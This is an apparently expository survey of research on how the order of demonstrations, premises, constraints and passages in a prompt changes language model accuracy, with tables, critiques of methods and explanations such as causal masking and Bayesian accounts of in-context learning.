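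Order seems to matter less in very long prompts. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) gave models hundreds or thousands of demonstrations for classification tasks and counted the answers that changed after a random shuffle. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling ten. Lu and colleagues found that more demonstrations don't help, but they used GPT-2, which can take in only about a thousand tokens.

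Bertsch and colleagues also sorted the demonstrations by label, as they might be in a file exported from a database. On Clinic-150, which sorts users' requests into 151 categories, grouping 1,169 demonstrations this way lowered the score of a version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points. A random shuffle of that many demonstrations would almost never produce such an order, so an evaluator who tested only shuffles wouldn't discover the problem.

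### Worked solutions and a larger model

Most of these results concern short labels. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations that include the full reasoning. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than those in Li and colleagues' study, with the same demonstrations arranged in a smooth order and an abrupt one, but did not try random orders on it.

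To do this, they turned each demonstration into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content as a point in space. An order of the demonstrations then traces a path through these points. In the smooth order, the path turns as little as possible, so each step from one problem to the next goes in roughly the same direction as the step before. In the abrupt order, it turns sharply. Both orders keep similar problems close together, so grouping alone can't explain a difference between them.

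With 16 demonstrations, GPT-5.2 solved 80.4% of a set of geometry problems in the smooth order and 72.7% in the abrupt one. In number theory the scores were 88.2% and 85.7%. With 128 demonstrations, the gap was less than a point in geometry and about three points in number theory. Each score comes from a single order, so any one gap could be partly chance. But the smooth order scored higher in all 16 comparisons, over two models, two subjects and four prompt lengths, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It is less certain that the smooth order beats an ordinary one. With the 16 demonstrations in their original order, GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% in geometry and 89.6% in number theory, where it did slightly better than with the smooth order.

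Chung and colleagues also argue that when the demonstrations contain reasoning, random reordering has a larger effect as their number grows, contrary to what Bertsch and colleagues found for labels. When Chung and colleagues repeated their experiment on a new set of demonstrations, the results only partly supported this. In number theory, the standard deviation of Qwen3-14B's score over five random orders stayed between 0.3 and 0.9 points from 16 demonstrations to 128, with no upward trend. For the older Llama 3.1 8B in geometry, it was 3.6 points with 16 demonstrations, 8.1 with 32 and 6.3 with 90. When the demonstrations contained solutions that Llama had written itself, the standard deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points, even though those solutions reached wrong answers.

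### Searching for a good order

An evaluator with spare labelled items can search for a good order directly. Kumar and Talukdar (2021) did this early on with a genetic algorithm in *Reordering Examples Helps during Priming-based Few-Shot Learning*. The algorithm scores 100 random orders of ten examples, keeps the best, combines pairs of them, makes a few random changes and repeats. On a fact-retrieval task, a model prompted this way got 40.3% right, compared with 18.9% for a method that learned trigger words from equally few examples. That method put no demonstrations in the prompt, so the gain isn't due to order alone.

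Batorski and Swoboda's method gives each demonstration a score that determines how early it tends to appear. It draws random orders based on these scores, then adjusts the scores to favour the orders that did best on labelled items. With 16 demonstrations, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 76.6% to 85.2% on Subj. On a benchmark of film reviews, a type of task on which GPT-3 had been very erratic, Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 91.8%.

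Li and colleagues drew 128 random orders, scored them on a development set of 1,000 labelled items, and used the highest-scoring one on the test items. About 250 development items were enough. They report that the chosen order reached 99% of the accuracy of the best order in classification and more than 95% in tasks where the model writes out its answer.

Those percentages overstate the method's benefit, because an average order does nearly as well by the same measure. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.8% on average, 66.9% with the chosen order and 69.6% with the best. The average is already 95% of the best, and the search recovered less than a third of the difference. The best of 128 scores is also partly luck, so the true difference is smaller. On DBPedia, where the same model was extremely sensitive to order, the search nearly doubled the score, from an average of 32.6% to 63.7%, close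 to the best order's 64.3%. But for Gemma 7B on DBPedia, the chosen order did slightly worse than average.

The orders that Li and colleagues found didn't transfer between benchmarks. On GSM8K, averaged over nine models, the best order for that benchmark scored 43.9%, while the order that had worked best on MATH scored 40.0%, the same as a random order. The result was similar when the best order for GSM8K was used on MATH. This isn't surprising, because Li and colleagues first sorted the demonstrations alphabetically, so each order was a rule like "put the example that comes fifth in the alphabet first", which has nothing to do with what the examples contain. A rule about content, such as putting easy problems before hard ones, would be more likely to transfer. Chung and colleagues' smooth ordering is a rule of this kind, and its advantage over the abrupt order held for both of their models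 and both subjects.

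## Changing the order of sentences, premises and instructions

Reordering the premises of a puzzle, the sentences of a story or the items in a list of instructions could also make older models much less accurate. Newer models that reason before answering are much less sensitive to order on simple logical tasks, but there is less evidence about long lists of instructions, and some of it is contradictory.

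### Rules in the order of the proof

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues, who tested models on nonsense puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts about a person called Alice, a list of if-then rules and a conclusion to prove. The proofs need 4 to 12 rules, and there are 200 puzzles for each number of rules. Every conclusion is provable, so a model that always answered "true" would get full marks on a yes-or-no test. Chen and colleagues therefore accepted an answer only if every step of the proof was valid.

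They listed the rules in five orders, from the order in which the proof uses them to the exact reverse. To measure how far an order is from that of the proof, they used Kendall's tau, which compares the rules two at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in proof order} - \text{pairs out of proof order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a proof uses rules 1, 2 and 3 in that order, which gives three pairs: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. The list 1, 3, 2 keeps two pairs in order and reverses one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The list 3, 2, 1 reverses all three pairs, so τ = −1. When τ is near 0, about half of the pairs are reversed.

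With 12 rules, the two stronger models produced valid proofs this often:

| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Proof order (τ = 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| τ = 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| τ = 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% |
| τ = −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| Reverse order (τ = −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% |

PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, got steadily worse as the list moved away from proof order. GPT-4-turbo did worst in the shuffled order closest to proof order. With 200 puzzles, that could be partly chance, but the pattern was clearer when Chen and colleagues added five irrelevant rules. GPT-4-turbo then scored 80.5% in proof order, 49.5% at τ = 0.5 and 72.5% in reverse. A reversed list still suits a proof that works back from the conclusion to the facts, whereas a half-shuffled list suits neither direction.

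The effect depended on how hard the puzzle was. With only four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% in every order. The weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, solved 30% and 16.5% of the 12-rule puzzles when the rules were in proof order, and at most 2% in any other order.

Chen and colleagues sorted the failures into three types: wrongly concluding that no proof existed, inventing a rule, and inventing a fact. Invented facts were usually the most common. GPT-4-turbo made this error on 1.5% of the 12-rule puzzles in proof order and on 10% to 12.5% in the other orders, while PaLM 2-L's rate rose from 8.5% to 30% when the rules were reversed. The models tended to use the rules in the order listed, so when the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes made up the fact it needed. GPT-3.5-turbo more often wrongly concluded that no proof existed. It did so on about a quarter of the puzzles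 in proof order and on half or more when the rules were shuffled.

Chen and colleagues also report that irrelevant rules magnify the order effect. Their scores for 12-rule proofs support this only in part ("shuffled" is the average of the three middle orders):

| Irrelevant rules | GPT-4-turbo, proof order | GPT-4-turbo, shuffled | PaLM 2-L, proof order | PaLM 2-L, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
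| 0 | 96.5% | 80.8% | 88.0% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 80.5% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 40.0% | 36.5% | 18.2% |

For GPT-4-turbo, the gap between proof order and shuffled order grows from about 16 points to 23, then shrinks to 17.5. As a share of the proof-order score, it keeps growing, from 16% to 30%. Chen and colleagues also tried grouping the useful rules at the beginning, middle or end of the list, with the irrelevant rules around them. This changed PaLM 2-L's scores by less than four points, much less than changing the order of the rules themselves did.

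Swapping just two premises can change a model's score. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on inferences that are reasonable but not certain. For example, adults have driving licences and Mary doesn't have one, so Mary probably isn't an adult. On inferences of this form, the GPT-4o models did better with the sentence about Mary first, while the GPT-4 Turbo models did worse, one of them falling below chance. On another form, swapping the premises raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80%. The correct answer to every question of that form was "yes", so a score of 0% means the model had answered "no" every time. The swap may therefore have changed its habitual answer rather than improved its reasoning.

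### Reordered word problems

In R-GSM, Chen and colleagues' 220 pairs of word problems, each problem has at least five sentences, and the question always stays last. All four models did worse on the reordered versions:

| Model | Original | Reordered | Reordered, among problems first solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 74.6% |
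| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 64.9% |

The last column shows changes that don't appear in the overall scores. GPT-3.5-turbo solved about 148 of the original problems. After reordering, it failed about 52 of those but solved about 18 that it had failed before. For GPT-4-turbo, almost all the changes were from solved to failed.

Chen and colleagues searched for orders that made a model fail, so these drops are larger than a random reordering would cause. A five-sentence problem with the question fixed at the end has 23 other orders. If a model fails in just one of them, a random reordering has a 1 in 23 chance of hitting it, but a long enough search will always find it. GPT-4-turbo's nine-point drop is therefore closer to a worst case than to the average, and R-GSM doesn't measure how much the score depends on an ordinary writer's choice of order. For some of the stories, it is also open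 to dispute whether the new order preserved the answer.

*Lost in Reordering* (2026) avoids this problem by using random orders, but its edit is harsher. It rearranges groups of words within Hindi versions of GSM8K problems. Hindi word order is fairly free, so a sentence can keep its meaning, but many of the results must read oddly. The score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, fell from 84.0% to 73.6%, and that of the older Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56.6% to 25.4%. Qwen3-30B lost only 3.7 points, less than the variation between its own random orders. The GPT-OSS-20B result shows that reordering can still lower the score of a model that reasons before answering, though Hindi is probably much rarer than English in its training text.

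### Reasoning models and reordered premises

In the newest test of premise order, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models lists of premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. The lines had 4 to 1,024 people. For the GPT models tested, including GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, reshuffling the premises changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

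This experiment compares one random order with another, because the original premises were already in random order. Over many problems, two random orders have the same expected score however sensitive the model is, because its losses on some problems cancel its gains on others. The result therefore can't show that premise order has stopped mattering. A comparison with proof order, like the one Chen and colleagues made, could show a large effect in the same model.

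Jiang and Zhai's results for GPT-5.4 are more informative, because they also count how often the two versions of a problem got answers that were both right or both wrong. Here the second version had its premises reshuffled and some of them reworded, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy":

| Reasoning effort | Original | Reshuffled and reworded | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
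| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

On this task, reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of premise order. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got exactly one version right in about a fifth of the pairs, though some of those differences would probably have occurred with identical prompts, since the answers were sampled. With high reasoning effort, this happened in fewer than 1 in 100 pairs, even though the edit included rewording, and rewording every premise had by itself lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by about ten points. The original premises were in random order, and putting them in proof order could hardly improve a score of 99.9%.

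However, the task is easier than it looks because the person at the front of a chain of "in front of" premises never appears behind anyone. A model can therefore answer from a single premise about one of the two people, a shortcut that Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. But they found that with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94.0% on the original prompts and 65.0% on the rewritten ones. The 2,048-person prompts also differed from the shorter ones in other ways, so length alone may not explain the result.

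A reordered or reworded problem can also take more computation even when the answer stays the same. On problems with up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort used an average of 2,052 reasoning tokens for the originals and 3,455 for the rewritten versions. Qwen3.5-27B, with a limit of 24,000 tokens, was nearly always right when it finished, on both versions. But it finished less often on the rewritten problems, so its accuracy over all prompts was 87.0% for the originals and 79.1% for the rewritten ones. A tight token limit could therefore cause a drop in accuracy that a looser limit would remove.

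Reasoning models still show order effects on harder logic. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used lists of conditions such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team". The model had to decide whether all the conditions could hold together and, if so, give an arrangement that satisfied them. They gave four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, each list in the order a program had built it and in a random order. The difference was statistically significant for all four families of problems tested, with p-values below 0.003 for three and 0.035 for the fourth, but these values don't measure how large the effect was.

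Shuffling did improve performance on one family of problems, where the program's order puts closely related conditions side by side. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that these neighbouring conditions misled the models into settling on a wrong structure too early. On another family, moving one crucial condition to different places in the list made no significant difference. The models often began by restating the problem as an unordered set of conditions, which would explain why its position didn't matter.

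These problems were also near the limit of what the models could do. On one family of problems, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.7% with five conditions to 40.0% with a hundred. Problem length also mattered in Chen and colleagues' results, where GPT-4-turbo showed no order effect with four rules but a clear one with twelve. The order effect may persist in stronger models but appear only in longer problems.

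*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the reasoning instead of the question. Large models were given worked reasoning for a competition problem and had to state the answer. Putting the lines of reasoning in random order lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 91.3% to 90.9%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose slightly. But extracting an answer from finished reasoning is a different task from deriving it, so these results don't settle whether the same models could solve a problem equally well from shuffled premises.

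Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which is to run the strongest reasoning models of 2026 on Chen and colleagues' proofs, in proof order and in other orders. Nor does anyone seem to have published R-GSM results for these models. Richardson and colleagues' fallacy puzzles should also be retested, because the results showing that reversing the premises had a significant effect on most models date from mid-2025.

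### Lists of instructions

Many prompts set several constraints at once, such as answering in French, avoiding commas and staying under 200 words. In *Order Matters: Investigate the Position Bias in Multi-constraint Instruction Following*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of such constraints affects how many a model obeys. They combined 200 tasks with ten sets of seven constraints and put each set in 12 orders, for 24,000 prompts. They ranked the constraints by how often models failed them, then scored each order from 1 (hardest first) to −1 (easiest first), using the same formula as Kendall's tau.

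The six models, which included Llama 3 in two sizes and GPT-4o mini, mostly did better when the hardest constraints came first. The share of constraints obeyed rose from 53.3% to 61.0% for Llama 3 8B and by about five points for Qwen2.5-7B. Answers that met all seven constraints remained rare, rising from 2.0% to 3.5% for Llama 3 8B.

"Hardest first" may not be the right description of what helped. Llama 3 8B's results by type of constraint are very uneven:

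| Type of constraint | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the answer | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Upper or lower case | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| How the answer starts or ends | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% |

Length constraints were about as hard for the model as language or punctuation constraints, but they gained almost nothing from the hard-first order. Because each type of constraint has a fixed difficulty, sorting by difficulty always puts the same types first. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of putting hard constraints first from the benefit of putting certain types, such as language, first. The second interpretation, that certain types benefit from coming first, is more useful to someone writing a prompt for this model.

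Zeng and colleagues also report improvements of about 25 points for both Llama 3 models, and later papers cite this figure as the size of the order effect. It comes from a different, multi-turn setting, in which the user first gives the task and then adds one constraint per turn. The model rewrites its answer each time, and only the last version counts. That version must still meet the early constraints after several rewrites, so reordering the constraints affects much more than the position of a line in a prompt.

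Some models seem to follow instructions better at the start of a list, and others at the end. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, had seven models write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts under 1 to 20 constraints, using 4,000 prompts. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models obeyed early constraints more often than late ones, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the late ones more often.

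The first pattern is less certain than the second because of how Purpura and colleagues calculated the results. For each position, they averaged over all the prompts long enough to have a constraint there. The first position therefore includes lists of every length, while the eighteenth includes only lists of 18 or more. Nearly all the models obeyed fewer constraints when a prompt had more than 15, so late positions would look worse even for a model that treated every position alike. The late advantage of Mixtral, Gemini and Claude appeared despite this bias.

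*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that a constraint's position in a list had almost no effect on whether it was followed. The study shuffled lists of 2 to 12 constraints and correlated position with success separately for each list length, to avoid mixing short lists with long ones. The strongest of the eleven correlations was −0.073, so position explained about half a percent of the variance in success. At some lengths early constraints were followed slightly more often, and at others late ones were.

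This is good evidence against a general rule such as "put the important things first", but order could still matter in a particular model or for a particular type of constraint. A correlation across all constraints would be close to zero if being placed early helped with some constraints and hurt with others, as Llama 3 8B's results suggest can happen. Pooling models with opposite tendencies would also bring the correlation close to zero.

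Order can also matter when the constraints belong to the problem itself. In *SCHEDBench* (2026), models had to draw up schedules from a written list of constraints, and the researchers measured how often the results violated them. Reordering the list changed the violation rate by 4.5 percentage points in the median model, in one direction or the other. For comparison, the researchers also measured how much the rate varied when only the random seed used to write out the problems changed. Five models moved by more than that:

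| Model | Change in violation rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 7.2 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.4 was therefore measurably sensitive to order in scheduling, although it was almost perfectly steady on Jiang and Zhai's chains. Those chains allow a shortcut that a schedule does not, since every constraint in a schedule can rule out part of the answer.

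No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for lists of writing instructions on the strongest reasoning models of 2026. Zeng and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest commercial models that Purpura and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2025.

### Phrases, passages and pairs of sentences

In *Prompt Phrase Ordering Using Large Language Models in HPC*, Thomason and Klasky tried every possible order of the independent phrases in a prompt. They ran a small Llama 3 model on GSM8K and on a template for summarising database metadata. They compared each phrase's average position in the best and worst prompts and concluded that order had a significant effect. They also counted how many positions differed between two orders, and found that small changes to a successful prompt could ruin it, "often by almost random chance".

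That last observation has two possible explanations. The model may react erratically to tiny changes in order, or the differences between the scores may have been largely noise, which would also give nearly identical orders unrelated scores. Trying every order makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, because the best and worst of many noisy scores will be far apart even if order has no effect. Testing the best and worst prompts again on new items would distinguish the two.

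Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, shuffled the inputs of five tasks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. In two of the tasks the shuffled parts were the answer options of a multiple-choice test, where GPT-4o's score changed by a point or less. The other three were to decide whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), which of two long answers a person would prefer (WebGPT), and which of up to ten passages best answers a query (MS MARCO). The scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's choices were right with how many of the right choices it found, and 1 is perfect. Without examples in the prompt, they changed as follows:

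| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| WebGPT | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| MS MARCO | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.43 |

Adding examples didn't reliably help. With three examples in the prompt, shuffling lowered GPT-4o mini's score on WebGPT from 0.55 to 0.48, the largest drop of all. Guan and colleagues report this drop as 14.6% because they divide the change by the score after shuffling. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives 12.7%.

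The inputs whose scores fell most were also the longest, and Guan and colleagues conclude that longer prompts are more vulnerable. With so few tasks, the effect of length is hard to separate from the other differences between them. Shuffling can also leave gaps in the middle of the MS MARCO passage lists. Some queries had fewer than ten passages, and the dataset fills the remaining places with blanks. In one example, the blanks move from places 9 and 10 to places 2 and 7. Some of the drop in score may be due to these gaps rather than to the new order of the passages.

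Shuffling nearly always lowered the scores, which is also odd. If the original order were arbitrary, a new one should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. Guan and colleagues suspect that training had adapted the models to certain orders, or had even included some of the test data. Either would give the models an advantage on the original order, and the drop in score would partly measure the loss of that advantage.

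## Why order changes a model's answer

Researchers have offered three main explanations for order effects. Most language models process text left to right, so they can't use later words when processing earlier ones. Models may also have adapted to orders common in their training text, as Guan and colleagues suspected. And if a prompt contains demonstrations, a model may treat them as evidence about what the task is, and that evidence can change with the order. More than one of these explanations can be true.

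### Left-to-right processing

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. In most models it does this through attention, a step in which each token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens. A restriction known as the causal mask limits this to earlier tokens. If $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens up to position $t$, the vector at that position is

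$$h_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

and nothing after position $t$ can change it.

In the prompt "Ravi left his keys at the office. Where are the keys?", the vector for "office" can't reflect the question, which comes later, so it is the same whatever question follows. The question's vectors can draw on the whole first sentence. If the question comes first, the vector for "office" can mark it as the answer, but the question's vectors can't draw on the sentence about Ravi. In both orders, the last token, from which the model predicts its answer, can draw on the whole prompt. The causal mask therefore explains how order can matter, but not which order is better.

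Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice reading tests. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, about the same as with no passage. Ok and Lee attribute the lower score to the options' vectors, which contain nothing from the passage when it comes last, so the model has to compare every option with the passage in a single step, at the last token.

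A long passage doesn't seem to make a model lose track of the options before it. In a test, the models repeated the options correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

Their test of whether the models were more used to seeing passages first is less convincing. They compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and responses, and found nearly the same gap (14.7 and 14.1 points). But both versions had the same pretraining, in which passages probably come before questions too.

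Models that don't work strictly from left to right provide better evidence. In Flan-T5, every token of the prompt can draw on every other, and the gap averaged 2.3 points. Two versions of Dream, which generates text by a different process called diffusion, scored between 77% and 80% in both orders, with gaps of −0.4 and 1.5 points. These models presumably also learned from text that puts passages first, so familiarity alone would have predicted larger gaps. FalconMamba-7B, which reads from left to right but doesn't use attention, had a gap of about 18 points. The important factor therefore seems to be the direction of processing, not attention itself. (BERT and similar models showed no gap either, but they scored no better than guessing and so had little accuracy to lose.)

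Ok and Lee then altered the flow of information directly:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, with the options blocked from drawing on it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with the options' vectors copied from the passage-first prompt | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |

The blocking experiment probably did more damage than intended, because accuracy fell well below the passage-last score. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 93% with the passage last, but blocking cut its accuracy from 97.8% to 24.5%, which is chance. Copying the vectors raised Qwen3-4B's score by 16.6 points but changed the Llama models' scores by between −5.6 and +1.5 points. Repeating the options is the most convincing of the three experiments because it doesn't alter the model, and it raised the average score of all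 21 models.

One of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. Putting the passage last lowered the score by 22.4 points when the correct option was A, but by only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, but the mask blocks all four options equally. A tendency to answer D when the passage is of little use would produce the same pattern.

If the mask causes the order effect, reasoning before answering should help, because the reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it. When it answered directly, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. When Ok and Lee asked it to think step by step, it scored 92.9% and 90.9%. This may also be why GPT-5.4 became much less sensitive to premise order when it reasoned.

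Repeating the entire prompt has a similar effect, because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gains weren't due to length alone.

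Repeating the prompt raised scores more when the answer options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. One of the largest gains was on a task built to show the effect, in which the model gets a list of 50 names and is then asked for the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score on this task from 21.3% to 97.3%. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one. They note that reasoning often starts by restating the request, which already repeats part of the prompt.

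### Making order invisible to the model

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, changed how models process a prompt so that the order of chosen parts can't affect the answer. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, starts from the fact that attention is a sum. In simplified form, token $i$ receives

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight, and $M_{ij}$ is the mask, which is 1 if token $i$ may draw on token $j$ and 0 if not. A sum is the same whatever order its terms are in. Order can therefore enter only through the mask and through the position codes, which mark where each token stands in the text and affect both $\alpha_{ij}$ and $v_j$.

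Set-Based Prompting changes both the positions assigned to tokens and which other tokens each one can draw on. Suppose the prompt is "Mina is older than Lena. Tom is older than Mina. Who is the oldest?" and each word is one token. Normally the premises occupy positions 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. Under Set-Based Prompting, both occupy positions 1 to 5, and the question starts at 6. Neither premise can draw on the other, but the question can draw on both. Swapping the premises then leaves every step of the calculation the same, so the answer can't change.

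*Set-LLM* (2025), which describes a model built on the same idea, explains why changing the position codes alone isn't enough. If two facts share positions and every word can draw on both, the model can't tell "Tom is tall, Mina is short" from "Tom is short, Mina is tall". In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' tests, changing only the mask reduced the effect of order much more than changing only the position codes, although the difference varied between models.

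The guarantee lowers some models' accuracy. With it, the Llama 2 models scored about as well on MMLU as they did with the answer options in a typical order, or better, but Llama 3 scored as badly as it did with its worst order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model does less computation, each option's vectors contain no information about the other options, and the input is unlike anything in training. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) addresses the third by training models on input in this form.

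Set-Based Prompting often worked better on demonstrations. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave models four labelled statements about finance as demonstrations, three with one label and one with the other, and put the odd one first or last. Ordinary prompting often scored lower than Set-Based Prompting, even when an item counted as correct if the model got it right in either order. Demonstrations suit the method because they don't depend on one another. The method is less suited to a long proof, where the premises are connected, because the model can't use one premise while processing another and has to make every connection after reading them all.

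### Orders that are common in training text

People usually state facts in the order readers need them. A model trained on such text may learn to use premises in the order given, which would explain why the models Chen and colleagues tested did best when the rules followed the order of the proof.

However, left-to-right processing would produce the same advantage. If "A is true" comes before "If A then B", the vector for B can already reflect that B is true, and a later rule can build on it. In reverse order, the model reads each rule before the fact that the rule needs. Running these proofs on a model like Dream, which doesn't have a strict left-to-right mask, would help tell the two explanations apart. If Dream still did better in proof order, that would point to the training text.

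Another approach is to change the training data. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by He and colleagues improved models' reasoning by training them on the same problems with the premises in different, logically equivalent orders. This suggests that training can help, but higher accuracy doesn't show what caused the order effect, because extra training on logic problems could raise accuracy by itself. A stronger test would train two copies of a model equally, one on shuffled premises and one on premises in proof order, and compare how much their scores still vary with order.

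### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that a model uses demonstrations to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the pattern will continue with "Polish". Formally, it averages over the possible patterns, or concepts, weighting each by how probable the prompt makes it:

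$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\, P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the model treated the demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ as separate pieces of evidence, the probability of a concept would be proportional to

$$P(c)\,P(d_1 \mid c)\,P(d_2 \mid c) \cdots P(d_n \mid c)$$

and a product, like a sum, doesn't depend on order. But the model learned from continuous documents, so it treats the prompt as one too. The probability of each demonstration then depends on those before it, including the jump from one to the next. Real biographies rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and how unlikely such a jump is depends on which two demonstrations are next to each other.

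Suppose that, leaving order aside, two demonstrations make "give the nationality" 1.5 times as probable as "give the occupation". In one order, the transition from the first to the second is twice as likely in texts about nationality as in texts about occupation, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. In the other order, it is half as likely, so the odds fall to 0.75 to 1 and the model favours occupation, the wrong task.

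Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly will reach the best possible accuracy, provided that each demonstration reveals more about the task than the odd jumps between demonstrations obscure. The order of randomly drawn demonstrations should therefore matter less as their number grows, which Bertsch and colleagues found but Lu and colleagues did not. The theorem assumes that each demonstration is drawn independently, so it doesn't cover sorting them by label, which greatly hurt performance in Bertsch and colleagues' experiment.

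The theorem also doesn't predict how large the effect will be with only a few demonstrations. To study that, Xie and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial text generated from five concepts. They tested ten sets of four demonstrations in all 24 orders, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points within a set. This resembles GPT-3's behaviour, but it isn't clear that Bayesian inference produced it, because the transformer had learned the text imperfectly. Even with 64 demonstrations it was right only about 60% of the time, while an LSTM, another type of network, reached 96%. Comparing the transformer's answers with the exact Bayesian answer for each order would show how much of the variation came from the evidence and how much from the transformer's errors.

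### How small edits change a model's internal state

Two mathematical analyses from 2026 try to explain prompt sensitivity in general, not just order effects. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask how much the probability of the correct answer can change between two prompts with the same meaning. They use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the model's internal vectors for the two prompts, and $\pi$ is the probability of the correct answer, then approximately

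$$|\log \pi(h_1) - \log \pi(h_0)| \le \|\nabla \log \pi(h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

The change in the log-probability is at most the distance between the two vectors multiplied by how steeply the log-probability changes around the first vector.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small models, each with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The steepness fell, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. They conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier they trained pulled images of the same class together.

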